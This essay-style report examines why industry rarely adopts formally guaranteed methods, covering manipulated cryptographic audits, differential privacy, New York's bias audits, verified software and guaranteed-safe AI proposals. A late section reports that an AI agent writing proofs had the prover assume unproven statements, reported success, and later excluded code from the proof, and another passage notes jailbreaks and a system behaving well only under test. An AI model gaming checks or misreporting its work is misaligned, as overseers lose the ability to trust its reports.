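Companies often want to prove something about a model without showing it to anyone. In cryptographic model certification, the company makes a commitment, which fixes the model while keeping it secret. It then gives the auditor a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the model passes a test and reveals nothing else about it. Customers can later check that the company is still using the same model.

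A cryptographic audit can certify a bad model even when the cryptography works perfectly. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that knows the audit data before it commits to a model, and so can prepare the training data to make the model do well on the audit and badly elsewhere. In the experiments, a model scored more than 99% on the audit data and less than 30% on fresh data from the same source. Other models approved men and women at almost equal rates in the audit, but at rates nearly 100 percentage points apart on other data. A proof that the company followed the correct training procedure would not help, because the company did follow it. Two standard statistical tests also failed to reveal the manipulation.

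The researchers examined nine published schemes and judged six at least partly vulnerable, three of them on the assumption that the auditor uses public data. They stress that the schemes' cryptography is not technically broken. Their experiments were demonstrations, mostly with decision trees, and do not show that any company has cheated in this way.

The remedy is to make the company commit to its model first and only then draw the audit data, so that neither the model nor its training can depend on them. With n fresh examples, the chance that the measured error rate differs from the true one by more than d is at most

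2e^(−2nd²).

For 10,000 examples and a d of 2 percentage points, this is less than 0.1%. An auditor who wants an error rate of at most 5% could therefore pass models with a measured rate of up to 7%, and be almost certain that none of them had a true rate above 9%. Halving d to 1 point takes 40,000 examples.

Auditors would have to keep collecting new data with correct answers, because a company that learns much about a test set can prepare for it next time. Zero-knowledge proofs also take more computation as the test set grows, and the result applies only while customers' data resemble the audit data. A company can weaken the protection behind a certificate of private training by its choice of training data, and Luck and colleagues have no complete remedy for this. Each person could sign their own record to prevent it, but the researchers leave an efficient version to future work.

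### Whether these faults explain low use

There is little sign that companies hold back because a rounding error can invalidate a proof, though that would be a reasonable concern. Most of the analysts whom Garrido and colleagues interviewed did not know what differential privacy was, so leaks in the last few digits cannot have put them off. The fairness practitioners and the Husqvarna researchers had other complaints. Only one participant in the registry interviews came close to this worry, suspecting that large companies were unsure how well private training works. These studies may have missed the concern, however, because they did not set out to ask about faulty implementations and people seldom mention problems they have never heard of.

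Many of the faults also look like normal engineering problems with practical remedies, such as using whole-number noise and running routine tests. Methods without a theorem have bugs too, and a company that only deletes names from its records gains nothing by avoiding a faulty noise generator. A proof at least gives a standard for checking the program, which allowed Cebere and colleagues to identify 13 violations.

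Firms have more reason for caution when the supplier may be dishonest. Murray found false certificates at the usual distances only after altering the weights, and the forged audits required a company that meant to deceive. A firm that verifies its own model can probably tolerate these gaps, but one that buys from a supplier it does not trust needs the proof more, and would have to insist on a check that allows for rounding and on audit data the supplier has never seen.

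## Who pays, who benefits and what the law asks

Even a company whose software has none of these faults must decide whether a guarantee is worth its price. It has a financial reason to adopt a method only if

(p₀ − p₁) × L + B > A + K + S.

Here p₀ is the yearly chance of a harmful failure without the method, p₁ is the chance with it, and L is what the failure would cost the company. B is any benefit from extra sales or easier compliance with the law. On the right, A is the revenue lost through lower accuracy, K is the cost of computation and S is the cost of staff. Harm to other people counts only if it costs the company money through fines, lawsuits or lost customers.

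This example uses invented numbers. A budgeting app has two million users, and its owner trains a model on their spending. Ordinary training carries a 2% chance per year of a serious leak, and private training cuts that to 0.2%. A leak would cost users $50 each, or $100 million in total, but would cost the company only $20 million.

| Yearly effect of private training | Company | Users |
|---|---|---|
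| Expected loss avoided | +$360,000 | +$1,800,000 |
| Extra sales | +$100,000 | |
| Lower accuracy | −$500,000 | |
| Computation | −$100,000 | |
| Staff | −$300,000 | |
| Total | −$440,000 | +$1,800,000 |

Users would gain about four times what the company would lose from private training, but the company still declines to use it. Each user could pay 22 cents a year to cover the company's loss and still benefit overall, but users cannot tell a privately trained model from an ordinary one, and a competitor could advertise "privacy" without paying for it. If a law raised the company's cost of a leak from $20 million to more than about $44 million, private training would pay for itself.

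The example leaves out what users lose when the model is less accurate, which could matter a lot in a medical app. It also assumes the company knows its risks.

### What practitioners told researchers

Many companies seem never to make this calculation. For *Security is not my field, I'm a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers about attacks that fool a model, corrupt its training data or extract private information from it. Some defences against these attacks, such as randomized smoothing and private training, have formal guarantees, while others do not. The researchers recruited participants through the freelancing platform Upwork and did not mention security or privacy in the job offer, so they did not favour people who already cared about these issues.

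Nearly half of the participants did not know about such attacks. Only one had put a defence in place, only one had tested a model for these weaknesses before release, and nobody monitored a running model for attacks. Most therefore had no estimate of p₀, and some of the estimates were wrong. One participant thought an attacker would first have to break into the company's internal systems, although the company let outsiders query its models. Another, who worked in banking, trusted the security team to stop any attack, although a client with ordinary access can sometimes extract data by querying a model.

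Participants who considered costs mentioned time, expert staff and lost accuracy. One with experience in military intelligence estimated that a proper defence would take three or four expensive specialists and millions of dollars a year. An analyst said a bank would not accept lower accuracy because the bank would lose money. Another participant thought customers would accept lower accuracy if an attack could destroy the whole project.

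Several participants also thought that defending the model was someone else's job, such as the security team's, the web developers' or the company owner's. Without someone responsible for a risk, nobody has a reason to compare it with the cost of a defence. Clients could create that reason, and one participant had taken security courses specifically to convince large clients. But participants doubted that clients knew about attacks on models, and Mink and colleagues knew of no certificate a client could ask for.

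The interviews also support the view that the methods are too hard to use. None of the participants knew of a ready-made defence, and many would have looked for one in the software libraries or cloud services they already used. The study shows which obstacles exist but not how common they are, because the sample was small and freelancers on Upwork may differ from other practitioners.

A more recent study, *Adopt a PET!* (Shafieinejad, He and Kacsmar, 2026), covers privacy technologies in general. It surveyed 22 people working in Canadian industry between May 2024 and January 2025. The researchers used an anonymous online survey with six open-ended questions because potential participants worried about their employers' restrictions on sharing information.

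Participants said they weigh a technology's benefits against its cost and the effort of fitting it into existing systems. One said a privacy measure can become a selling point if clients want it. Another said their company had to explain to customers why it used technologies that big corporations had not fully adopted. The benefit of an unfamiliar method such as differential privacy could therefore be close to zero, or even negative, until larger firms use it.

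Regulation strongly motivated some participants. One had hired a consultant because "we would be fined so fast" for missing a requirement. Others said that the rules did not cover their data or that they relied on cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft to keep them compliant. When asked in the survey to name a widely adopted privacy technology, participants named encryption, access control, password managers and anonymisation. Nobody mentioned differential privacy, but some named antivirus software and other things that researchers would not count as privacy technologies.

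They may still have heard of it, because the question was about widely adopted technologies. The researchers also recruited through a non-profit institute's mailing list and their own contacts, and collected no demographic data. But the answers fit those from the nine companies that Garrido and colleagues studied, which also relied on traditional anonymisation.

### What privacy law accepts

Privacy law gives companies little legal advantage for having a proof. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation does not apply to anonymous data, meaning data from which nobody could identify a person by means they are reasonably likely to use. A company could cite differential privacy as evidence that its data are anonymous, but the regulation doesn't mention the method or set a value for ε. The company would still have to convince a regulator, and a competitor with weaker anonymisation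 could try to do the same.

The US health privacy rules (HIPAA) make a weaker method than differential privacy especially attractive. A hospital can share records after removing 18 listed kinds of identifier, such as names and telephone numbers, as long as it does not actually know that someone could identify a patient from the rest. It doesn't need a statistician to check the list. The rules also let an expert certify that the risk of identification is very small, and differential privacy could help there. But a hospital that has already met the list's requirements gets no further legal benefit from adding the noise that differential privacy requires.

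Canada has a similar problem. Shafieinejad and colleagues report that Canadian regulators worry about companies setting their own standards for anonymisation, because their methods are unclear and vary from firm to firm. A federal bill to reform privacy law stalled when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. Shafieinejad and colleagues suggest that research institutes and industry leaders develop codes of practice and certificates. If a certificate distinguished methods with a proved limit on disclosure from those that only delete names, companies would have a reason to pay for the stronger method.

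The law can also work against methods with formal guarantees. Since June 2026, it has barred the US Census Bureau from adding noise to its statistics.

### New York's bias audits and the retreat from enforcement

New York City tried to create an incentive for fairness work by making companies publish measurements. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, bars employers from using certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

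*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) explains the calculation that Local Law 144 requires. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the selection rates are 50% and 40%, and the impact ratio for women is 40%/50% = 0.8. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb that US federal agencies have used, a ratio below 0.8 suggests discrimination. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool. The law also gives employers no credit for using a mitigation algorithm with a proved limit.

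Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for audits and found 44 reports, covering 116 audits, published by early November 2024. They found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, although more than 98% of these companies use software to manage applications. The other 96% or so did not necessarily break the law, because some of that software makes no automated decisions and employers have a lot of freedom to decide whether the law covers their tool. *Null Compliance* (2024), a paper about the law, is named after this problem, that a missing audit does not show whether an employer has ignored the law or is exempt.

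Missing data make the published ratios hard to trust. Suppose a tool advances 200 of 400 men and 180 of 400 women, which gives a ratio of 0.9, above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8. Another 200 applicants did not state their sex, and the tool advanced 20 of them. If all 200 were women, the rate for women would be 200 of 600, or 33%, and the ratio would fall to 0.67. Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often hide a violation of the four-fifths rule in this way.

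Enforcement of New York City's Local Law 144 was also weak. The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement system "ineffective", according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). When auditors made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the responsible department. The law provides for civil penalties, and the city has promised improvements (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*).

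*City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (Columbia News Service, 2024) reports that some employers avoided the tools altogether, even without enforcement. This spared them the audit and the risk of embarrassing numbers, but their applicants were not necessarily better off, because human recruiters discriminate too and the law does not require audits of recruiters' decisions.

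Companies now have less federal incentive to work on fairness. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact. The order did not repeal the federal employment law that lets rejected applicants sue over disparate impact. But in the interviews by Black and colleagues, lenders said they had fair-lending teams mainly because of regular inspections by regulators. If inspectors stop looking for disparate impact, companies will probably spend less on finding and reducing it.

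The EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring and lending, to examine their data for bias, but it sets no numerical limit on the difference between groups. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027. Companies that expected a delay had less reason to start early.

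### Cheaper substitutes

Companies that decline a formal guarantee usually delete names, restrict access to data, test their models or hire an auditor instead. These measures often cost less, seldom reduce a model's accuracy much and are familiar to regulators and clients. Tests and audits can also cover a whole product, including parts that have no precise specification.

A substitute also makes the guarantee less valuable to the company. Suppose the owner of the budgeting app can halve the chance of a leak, from 2% to 1%, by spending $50,000 a year on access controls and testing. That saves an expected $200,000, so the company does it. Private training would then reduce the chance only from 1% to 0.2%, which is worth $160,000 to the company instead of $360,000. The company's yearly loss from adopting private training rises from $440,000 to $640,000, even though users would still gain $800,000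 from it.

Chatbot companies face this choice when they study how people use their products. They want to know which topics are popular and whether anyone is misusing the chatbot, but conversations can contain medical, legal and other private details.

Anthropic's system for this, Clio, protects privacy in several layers but has no formal guarantee. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out private information. The system groups similar summaries, discards small groups and has a model describe each remaining group, again without private details. Another model then removes any descriptions that seem to reveal too much. In a test on 5,000 conversations, *Clio* (2024) reports that these layers reduced private information to undetectable levels. Anthropic later applied the system to more than four million conversations to study which work tasks people use its chatbot for.

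Clio's protection depends on language models following instructions, and a new model might follow them differently. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, therefore designed a differentially private alternative at Google:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, and a second model turns the summary into a list of numbers.
2. A differentially private algorithm uses these lists to find the centres of groups of similar conversations.
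3. The program adds noise to the size of each group and drops groups that appear too small.
4. In each remaining group, a language model chooses up to five keywords for each of a sample of conversations, from a fixed list of about 200. The program adds noise to the keyword counts and keeps the most frequent ones.
5. A language model writes a description of the group from those keywords alone.

The proof holds however badly the language models perform. Even if a model picks a revealing keyword, one conversation can change only five counts, and the noise hides the change. The model in step 5 receives no conversations, so it uses none of the privacy budget.

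Liu and colleagues compared Urania with a simplified version of Clio, because Anthropic had not published Clio's code. They used a public collection of chatbot conversations and measured how many of the simplified Clio's topics Urania also found. They also asked a language model which system's summary better described a given conversation. Each ε value in the table is the sum of the privacy losses from all the steps, including building the keyword list.

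| Urania's setting | Total ε | Topics found | Judge preferred Urania |
|---|---|---|---|
| No noise | no limit | 91% | not given |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72% | 62% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46% | 65% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27% | 69% |
| High privacy | 5 | 8% | 64% |

At its "high privacy" setting, Urania misses 92% of the topics, yet the privacy guarantee is still weak. One conversation can change the probability of an output by a factor of about 148. The number of groups falls from about 3,700 at the weakest privacy setting to 300 at the strongest. Small groups are the hardest to preserve under noise, so a company looking for a new and still rare kind of misuse could easily miss it.

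The judge's preference for Urania is weak evidence that its summaries are good. When a model scored each system's summaries separately from 1 to 5, both systems averaged below 1.4, so the judge was mostly choosing between two poor descriptions. Comparing summaries of individual conversations also does not penalise a system for the topics it misses. Liu and colleagues attribute much of the loss to their clustering algorithm, so a better algorithm might reduce it. *SHIP* (2026), a newer private method for the same task, uses Urania as a baseline.

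The guarantee also applies to each conversation separately, so someone who has ten conversations about the same illness could have a total ε ten times as large. Liu and colleagues leave protection across all of a user's conversations to future work.

There is evidence, though, that the formal method protects people better. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) found that an attacker could get private information past the protections of a Clio-like system, including the model that checks the descriptions. Urania resisted the attack much better even at ε = 25, because its noise sometimes produced false details. The theorem sets practically no limit at that value, so the evidence comes from the test rather than the proof. *CLIOPATRA* also notes Urania's substantial loss of usefulness.

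The choice between Clio and Urania follows the same pattern as the budgeting app example. A company that uses Clio gets detailed results immediately, while its users would bear most of the harm from a leak. With Urania, the company would lose most of the detail it wanted, and few users would ever learn which system it had chosen.

### When many firms have to switch together

In online advertising, even a company that wanted to use a private method would have depended on others. Websites and advertisers have long relied on third-party cookies, small files that let an outside company recognise the same browser on many sites. In 2019 Google announced the Privacy Sandbox, a set of Chrome tools meant to replace these cookies.

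Two of the tools had formal guarantees. Attribution Reporting told advertisers whether their ads led to purchases, and Private Aggregation produced statistics across websites. *On the Differential Privacy and Interactivity of Privacy Sandbox Reports* (2024) showed that reports from both can satisfy differential privacy. Other tools in the set limited tracking in less formal ways.

A website gains little from such tools unless advertisers use them too. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a site earns $100 from ads with cookies, $60 if it switches alone and $80 if everyone switches. No site would want to switch first. Because $80 is less than $100, the sites would not agree to switch together either, unless someone took the cookies away.

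Google controlled Chrome and could have done that, but it also sells advertising. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) feared that removing third-party cookies would favour Google's own advertising business, and in 2022 it accepted binding commitments from Google. The CMA later said that the original plan could have weakened competition without its oversight. Mozilla's Firefox has kept third-party cookies separate for each site by default since 2021.

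In tests in the first half of 2024, websites earned around 30% less per ad shown without third-party cookies, even with the new tools, according to the CMA's *Testing of Google’s Privacy Sandbox proposals* (2025). This figure covers the whole change, so it does not isolate the loss caused by the noise. Only some of the industry took part, and many testers expected better results if more companies used the tools. Google also improved some of the tools afterwards.

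In July 2024 Google gave up its plan to remove third-party cookies. In *A new path for Privacy Sandbox on the web*, Chavez (2024) wrote for the company that the transition "requires significant work by many participants" and would affect everyone in online advertising. He proposed letting users choose whether to allow the cookies, but Google dropped the planned prompt in April 2025. From then on, advertisers had no deadline for replacing a technology that still worked.

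Google retired most of the tools on 17 October 2025, including both that used differential privacy. Chavez (2025), in *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies*, attributed the decision to industry feedback about the tools' expected value and to "their low levels of adoption". Adoption was low, but Google's decision to keep the cookies had removed the main incentive to adopt the tools.

Grib, Verna and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of Google's Privacy Sandbox*, measured that adoption by visiting the 10,000 most popular websites every week from June 2025 to January 2026. Although 265 organisations had registered to use the restricted tools, only 50 outside companies called any Privacy Sandbox tool in the first week, and 41 in the last. The decline began before Google announced the retirement. Adoption looks much higher when measured by websites instead of companies, because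 some of those companies were very large. Attribution Reporting ran on about 21% of the sites where the researchers accepted cookies.

The exception was CHIPS, a Privacy Sandbox tool that keeps a separate cookie for each website. It was active on about half of the sites, and Google is keeping it. It has no differential privacy guarantee, but a developer can adopt it by adding one attribute to a cookie, without waiting for advertisers to change their systems.

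Google says it will work with other browser makers on a common standard for measuring whether ads succeed while protecting privacy. This would let an advertiser build one system for several browsers, which would lower the cost of adoption. But as long as Chrome allows third-party cookies, advertisers can get more precise data from those than from the standard.

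## Formally verified software that industry does use

Companies face similar costs and incentives with machine learning and with conventional software, in which programmers write every rule themselves. Yet Firefox, the Linux kernel and Amazon's cloud all depend on formal proofs in some way. These cases help to show which obstacles matter most, because they are evidence that proofs are not always too expensive or too difficult for industry.

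### Cryptographic code

Browsers encrypt traffic with short, intricate routines, and a tiny mistake in one can expose everything it protects. In 2016, after high-profile flaws such as Heartbleed, Microsoft Research, the French institute INRIA and Carnegie Mellon University began writing formally verified replacements. *Project Everest* (Project Everest Team, 2025) reviews nearly nine years of this work.

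The team proved that each routine computes what the algorithm's mathematical definition requires for every input, and ruled out memory errors and basic timing leaks. The main library, HACL*, has 212,000 lines of specification and proof, from which a tool generates 101,000 lines of ordinary C code. Mozilla took about 17 algorithms from it for Firefox, and Python adopted much of the library after a published vulnerability. The Linux kernel uses the team's code in a virtual private network. Chrome and Firefox also use code from Fiat Cryptography, a similar project at MIT CSAIL.

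The team expected few companies to accept slower cryptography, even if it was proven correct. Its first assembly version of AES-GCM, which encrypts most secure web traffic, was 6.5 times slower than the version in the popular library OpenSSL. The researchers therefore proved OpenSSL's far more complicated code correct and matched its speed. Customers could also copy a few readable files into their own projects without adopting a whole new library or learning how the proofs worked.

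### The seL4 kernel

The kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware, so any bug in it can compromise the whole machine. seL4 is an unusually small kernel whose C code has been proved to do what its specification requires, and a program has checked every step of the proof. Further proofs show that seL4 can keep applications from reading or changing each other's data without permission.

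*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) reports that the seL4 kernel took 2.2 person-years to design and write, and its correctness proof took 20.5. Nine of those went into general tools that other projects could reuse. According to *seL4* (Heiser, 2026), the original proof had 200,000 lines for 8,500 lines of C, or about 24 lines of proof per line of code.

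The whole effort cost $362 per line of code, or about $3.1 million. That is expensive for ordinary software, but Klein and colleagues cite an industry rule of thumb of $1,000 per line for a demanding security certificate that requires less assurance. The proof also uncovered 144 defects in the C code, after testing and early use had found only 16. The verified version was a little slower, taking 227 processor cycles to send a message between two programs, compared with 188 for the fastest unverified one.

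A cost of $3.1 million comes to $3,100 per device across a thousand devices and about $3 per device across a million. Heiser says only a component that can be reused in this way can justify the effort. NIO's electric cars have used seL4 since 2024, and an aircraft communication system and some national security systems also use it.

Still, adoption of seL4 has been slow since the team finished the correctness proof in 2009. A competing system, QNX, runs in more than 275 million cars, although researchers have found critical vulnerabilities in it. Heiser blames poor usability. seL4 has no file system, networking or device drivers of its own, and most successful deployments so far were by teams that either had close help from its creators or hired several graduates of his university. He thinks new operating systems built on seL4 have now solved this problem, but his university develops one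 of them.

Buyers also have to check what seL4's proofs cover. The proofs assume that the hardware works correctly, apply only to a single processor core, and do not rule out timing leaks. A carmaker that uses seL4 therefore has a guarantee for its cars only if they run a configuration that the proofs cover.

Regulation has done little to reward proofs here too. The seL4 Summit 2026 abstracts describe a deadlock in which investors wait for a market, buyers wait for regulators to require verification, and regulators wait for the technology to mature. An early draft of the EU's cybersecurity standard for operating systems did not mention formal verification, so the maker of a verified system would have had to produce weaker evidence as well, such as a scan for memory errors. The drafters have since accepted three proposals from June Andronick, head of the seL4 Foundation, to include it. The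 law behind the standard applies in full from December 2027.

### Amazon's access policies

Amazon's cloud customers write policies that state who may read or change their data, and a mistake can make private files public. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues) describes Zelkova, a tool that translates a policy into a logical formula. Zelkova then calls a solver, which either finds values that make the formula true or proves that none exist.

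Suppose one rule in a policy lets anyone read the folder "reports", and a second rule, which overrides the first, blocks all requests from outside the office. To check whether an outsider can read anything, Zelkova has the solver search for a request that comes from outside and that the policy allows. The solver proves that no possible request meets both conditions. If the second rule blocked outsiders only from "reports/2026", the solver would return a counterexample, such as an outside request for a file in "reports/2025".

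Amazon still had to decide what makes a policy "public". One criterion is whether the policy allows access from more than a set number of internet addresses (D'Antoni, Gacek and colleagues, 2024, *Projective Model Counting for IP Addresses in Access Control Policies*). The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, but it is precise and customers can understand it.

Amazon's customers can benefit from formal verification without knowing any logic. Gacek says in *Semantic Analysis of AWS Access Control* that Zelkova is the basis of a feature that stops customers from accidentally exposing their storage. cvc5, one of the solvers Amazon uses, handles about a billion calls a day across several of the company's tools, according to the University of Washington's *How academic collaboration delivers real-world security to Amazon customers*.

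### Memory safety in Rust

Programs in C and C++ can write past the end of a list or use memory they have already freed, and attackers exploit such errors. The language Rust prevents most of them with rules about ownership. Each piece of data has one owner, and the program frees the memory when the owner no longer exists. Other parts of the program can borrow the data, but at any moment either several parts can read it or one part can change it. The compiler, which turns source code into a runnable program, rejects code that breaks these rules. Programmers have to arrange their code to satisfy the compiler, but they don't have to write a specification or a proof.

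In 2025, memory errors made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities for the first time (Vander Stoep, 2025, *Rust in Android*). Google found about 1,000 times fewer memory errors per line in Android's Rust code than in its C and C++ code. According to The Hacker News (2025), Google also rolled back Rust changes a quarter as often as other changes, and the Rust changes spent 25% less time in review. Newer code and different programmers may explain part of these gaps, but they can hardly explain a 1,000-fold difference in memory errors.

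Rust saves Google's developers time and protects its users, while few machine-learning methods with formal guarantees do both. Rust's memory-safety guarantee is incomplete, because programmers can mark sections of code as "unsafe", where the compiler enforces fewer rules. *Rust in Android* analyses a memory flaw in Rust code that Google caught just before release.

### How the machine-learning methods compare

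The table compares these cases with the four machine-learning families on features that probably helped the software succeed.

| Method | Short, stable specification | Reuse of the proof | Loss of speed or accuracy | Known, costly failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified cryptography | Yes | Very wide | Almost none | Yes |
| seL4 | Yes | Wide | Small | Yes |
| Access policies | Yes | New proof per policy, but automatic | None | Yes |
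| Rust | Yes, the same for all programs | New check per program, but automatic | Small | Yes |
| Differential privacy | Yes, apart from ε and the unit of privacy | Wide | Small only with very large datasets | Sometimes |
| Fairness algorithms | No, the definitions conflict | Little | Some | Mainly where regulators inspect |
| Neural-network verification | Only for networks with a few well-understood inputs | Little | Large with certified training | Yes, in aviation |
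| Conformal prediction | Yes | Wide | None in the split version | Seldom |

The verified software that industry uses differs from machine-learning methods with formal guarantees more clearly in how far its proofs can be reused than in how hard the mathematics is. A cryptographic routine can stay the same for years, so each new user reduces the proof effort per user. A bank's lending model serves one bank, and a proof about its weights no longer applies once the bank retrains it. Differential privacy is closer to cryptography because the proof for a noise mechanism holds for any data. Among the machine-learning methods with formal guarantees, it also has the best-documented use at large companies.

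Conformal prediction has a clear specification, a reusable proof and no loss of accuracy, but there is little evidence that companies use it. One likely reason is that they don't fear the failure it prevents. A browser maker has an emergency if its encryption breaks, but a company may never notice that its forecast intervals are too narrow.

These software cases are mostly successes, so they cannot show that any of the features is essential. Some of Project Everest's work doesn't fit the pattern, and it suggests that a company will pay for a specification to be written if it fears failure enough. Microsoft's cloud had no short specification for many of its network messages, so engineers had to reconstruct the formats of more than a hundred kinds from existing code. They wrote about 5,000 lines of descriptions, which a tool turned into 30,000 lines of formally verified C. Since 2021 this code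 has checked the outer headers of every message that enters or leaves the cloud's virtual networks. The product teams allowed it to reduce throughput by at most 2%, and in places it is faster than the code it replaced.

The project also wrote code for the TLS handshake, in which a browser and a website agree on encryption keys. The code implemented a public standard and had a huge potential market, but the project's expert team never finished the machine-checked proof. Microsoft still used the code in early versions of a new network protocol because it needed a working implementation, and later replaced it with its own unverified library.

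### What AI has changed

Language models are well suited to writing proofs because a proof is hard to find but easy to check. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) points out that nobody has to trust the model, since the checker rejects any incorrect proof.

AI already saves a lot of labour in verification. Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore used Claude to help verify the ownership rules of Move, a language for financial contracts. The 39,000 lines took 27 working days instead of an estimated five to six months, according to Lean (2026), the project behind the proof checker he used. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) describes a 7,800-line proof about a compiler that took about 96 hours, whereas a comparable proof had taken its author several months by hand. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification*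 (2026) reports that an AI system proved up to 77.6% of the seL4 theorems in a test and reduced experts' proof-writing effort by 71.1% on average. However, seL4's proofs are public, so the models may have seen some of them in training.

In *The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026), AI agents wrote security software and the proofs about it. The prover confirmed 49,280 statements about nearly 78,000 lines of code, a small part of which a person had written. One encryption method took about six hours of supervision, compared with about six weeks for a junior developer. Philipp estimates a 20- to 40-fold saving but warns that this rests on a single comparison. For most of the code, the proofs show only that it avoids certain failures while running, such as overflows, and not that it computes the right result.

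*Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) estimates that proving all of seL4's 70,000 to 140,000 goals with an existing AI agent would cost $0.9 million to $1.8 million in computation. At Klein and colleagues' rates, the original 11 person-years of kernel-specific proof cost about $1.5 million. The new estimate probably covers many more proofs, since seL4's proofs have grown to over a million lines. AI may save more on maintenance. Tweag (2026) calls maintenance one of the biggest costs of formal proofs, because even a small change to a program can break them.

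### Why cheaper proofs are not enough

Philipp's project also shows that a prover can accept code that is wrong or unproven. In SSH, a protocol for logging in to remote computers, the agent swapped two inputs in the formula for the encryption keys. The prover accepted the code because nobody had specified the formula. The mistake appeared only when the program exchanged an encrypted message with OpenSSH, an independent implementation. In another module, the agent failed to prove some statements, told the prover to assume them and reported success. A human reviewer caught this, and Philipp banned such assumptions, but the agent then began to exclude code from the proof.

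SSH has a written standard and other implementations to test against, but "fair" and "harmless" have neither. An AI could prove that a lending model satisfies demographic parity or that it satisfies equalized odds, but the proof would not establish which criterion the bank should use. An AI could also propose a definition of "harmless", but people would have to judge whether it matched what they meant, without an existing implementation like OpenSSH to test it against.

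A proof also needs a description of the program's surroundings. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) notes that the developers of one tool for checking device drivers spent decades building and maintaining accurate models of the operating system. A chatbot's surroundings include its users, who are much harder to model than an operating system.

Cheap labour also doesn't make a large network easy to analyse. Programmers usually know why their code should work, and a proof can follow their reasoning. In the larger stage of the seL4 proof, 80% of the effort went into invariants, which are facts that stay true throughout a run. Training produces a network's weights without such reasoning, so a short proof may not exist, and the search for one can still grow exponentially. AI can help people write better verifiers, as it did with Vibecheck, but no prover can prove a property that the network doesn't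 have.

### Checking a chatbot's answers against rules

Amazon sells a service that avoids analysing the network and checks its answers instead. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) announced its general release in August 2025. It works like this:

1. The customer uploads a document, such as an airline's ticket rules.
2. The system translates the document into logical rules and variables, which the customer can review and edit.
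3. When a chatbot answers a question, several language models translate the exchange into the same variables.
4. A solver checks whether the translated answer agrees with the rules.

In an example from AWS, passengers must e-mail any spelling correction to their name within 24 hours of buying the ticket. Suppose a passenger who bought a ticket 30 hours ago asks for a correction, and the chatbot tells her to send an e-mail. The solver compares 30 hours with the 24-hour limit and proves that the answer breaks the rule. But if she wrote "yesterday morning" and the models translated this as 20 hours, the solver would approve the wrong answer even though its logic was correct.

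The proof therefore covers only the step from translated rules to translated answer. In *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?*, AWS tells customers to test the translation with sample questions and answers. The "up to 99% accuracy" that Amazon advertises for detecting correct responses was measured rather than proved. Even at 99%, a chatbot that gives a million answers a day would receive about 10,000 wrong verdicts a day.

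The service also needs precise rules. Amazon warns, in a post that HKU SPACE AI Hub (2025) republished, that the service isn't suitable for ambiguous situations or subjective decisions that require human judgement. An airline could use it to check what a chatbot tells passengers about refund deadlines, but not whether a reply to a distressed passenger might do harm.

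## Proposals to prove that advanced AI is safe

Amazon's service checks a chatbot's answers against a company's written rules. Some AI safety researchers want to check the actions of much more powerful systems in a similar way, using a mathematical model of the world. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) named this family of proposals. Its 17 authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known researchers in AI.

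Some proponents of such proofs argue that testing alone cannot give enough confidence in a dangerous system. Experts evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safety measures within a day of its release. A capable system might also behave well only when it recognises a test. These proponents compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and a better theory of structures later cut the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade.

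### A world model, a specification and a verifier

A guaranteed safe system needs a world model, which describes mathematically what would happen after each possible action. It also needs a safety specification, which defines the acceptable outcomes. A verifier then tries to prove that a proposed action meets the specification if the world behaves as the model describes.

Suppose an AI plans a town's electricity supply. In the world model, which uses invented numbers, the town will need 120 to 150 megawatts (MW) over the next hour. Two power lines share the load equally, and each can safely carry 100 MW. A local gas plant can add up to 60 MW. Each line has at most a 0.1% chance of failing within the hour, and if one fails, the other has to carry the whole load. Under the specification, the chance of overloading a line must be at most 0.01% per hour.

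The AI first proposes leaving the gas plant off to save money. Each line would then carry at most 75 MW, but if one failed, the other might have to carry 150 MW. The chance of a failure could be as high as 0.2%, so the verifier rejects the plan. The AI next proposes running the gas plant at full power. The two lines would then carry at most 90 MW in total, which either could carry alone. The verifier proves that no overload can happen in this model and approves the plan.

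The verifier's work is mechanical, but the specification requires human judgement. Someone has to decide whether a 0.01% risk is worth the price of the gas, and Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally leave such choices to collective deliberation. People also have to notice loopholes. An AI could meet this specification by disconnecting the town, because a line that carries no power cannot overload. Experts also have to check the world model, which here assumes that the gas plant never fails, although a storm could bring down the plant and a power line together.

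The proposal allows for errors in the model. If the model has at most a probability q of being wrong at each of n steps, a plan that is safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least

(1 − q)ⁿ.

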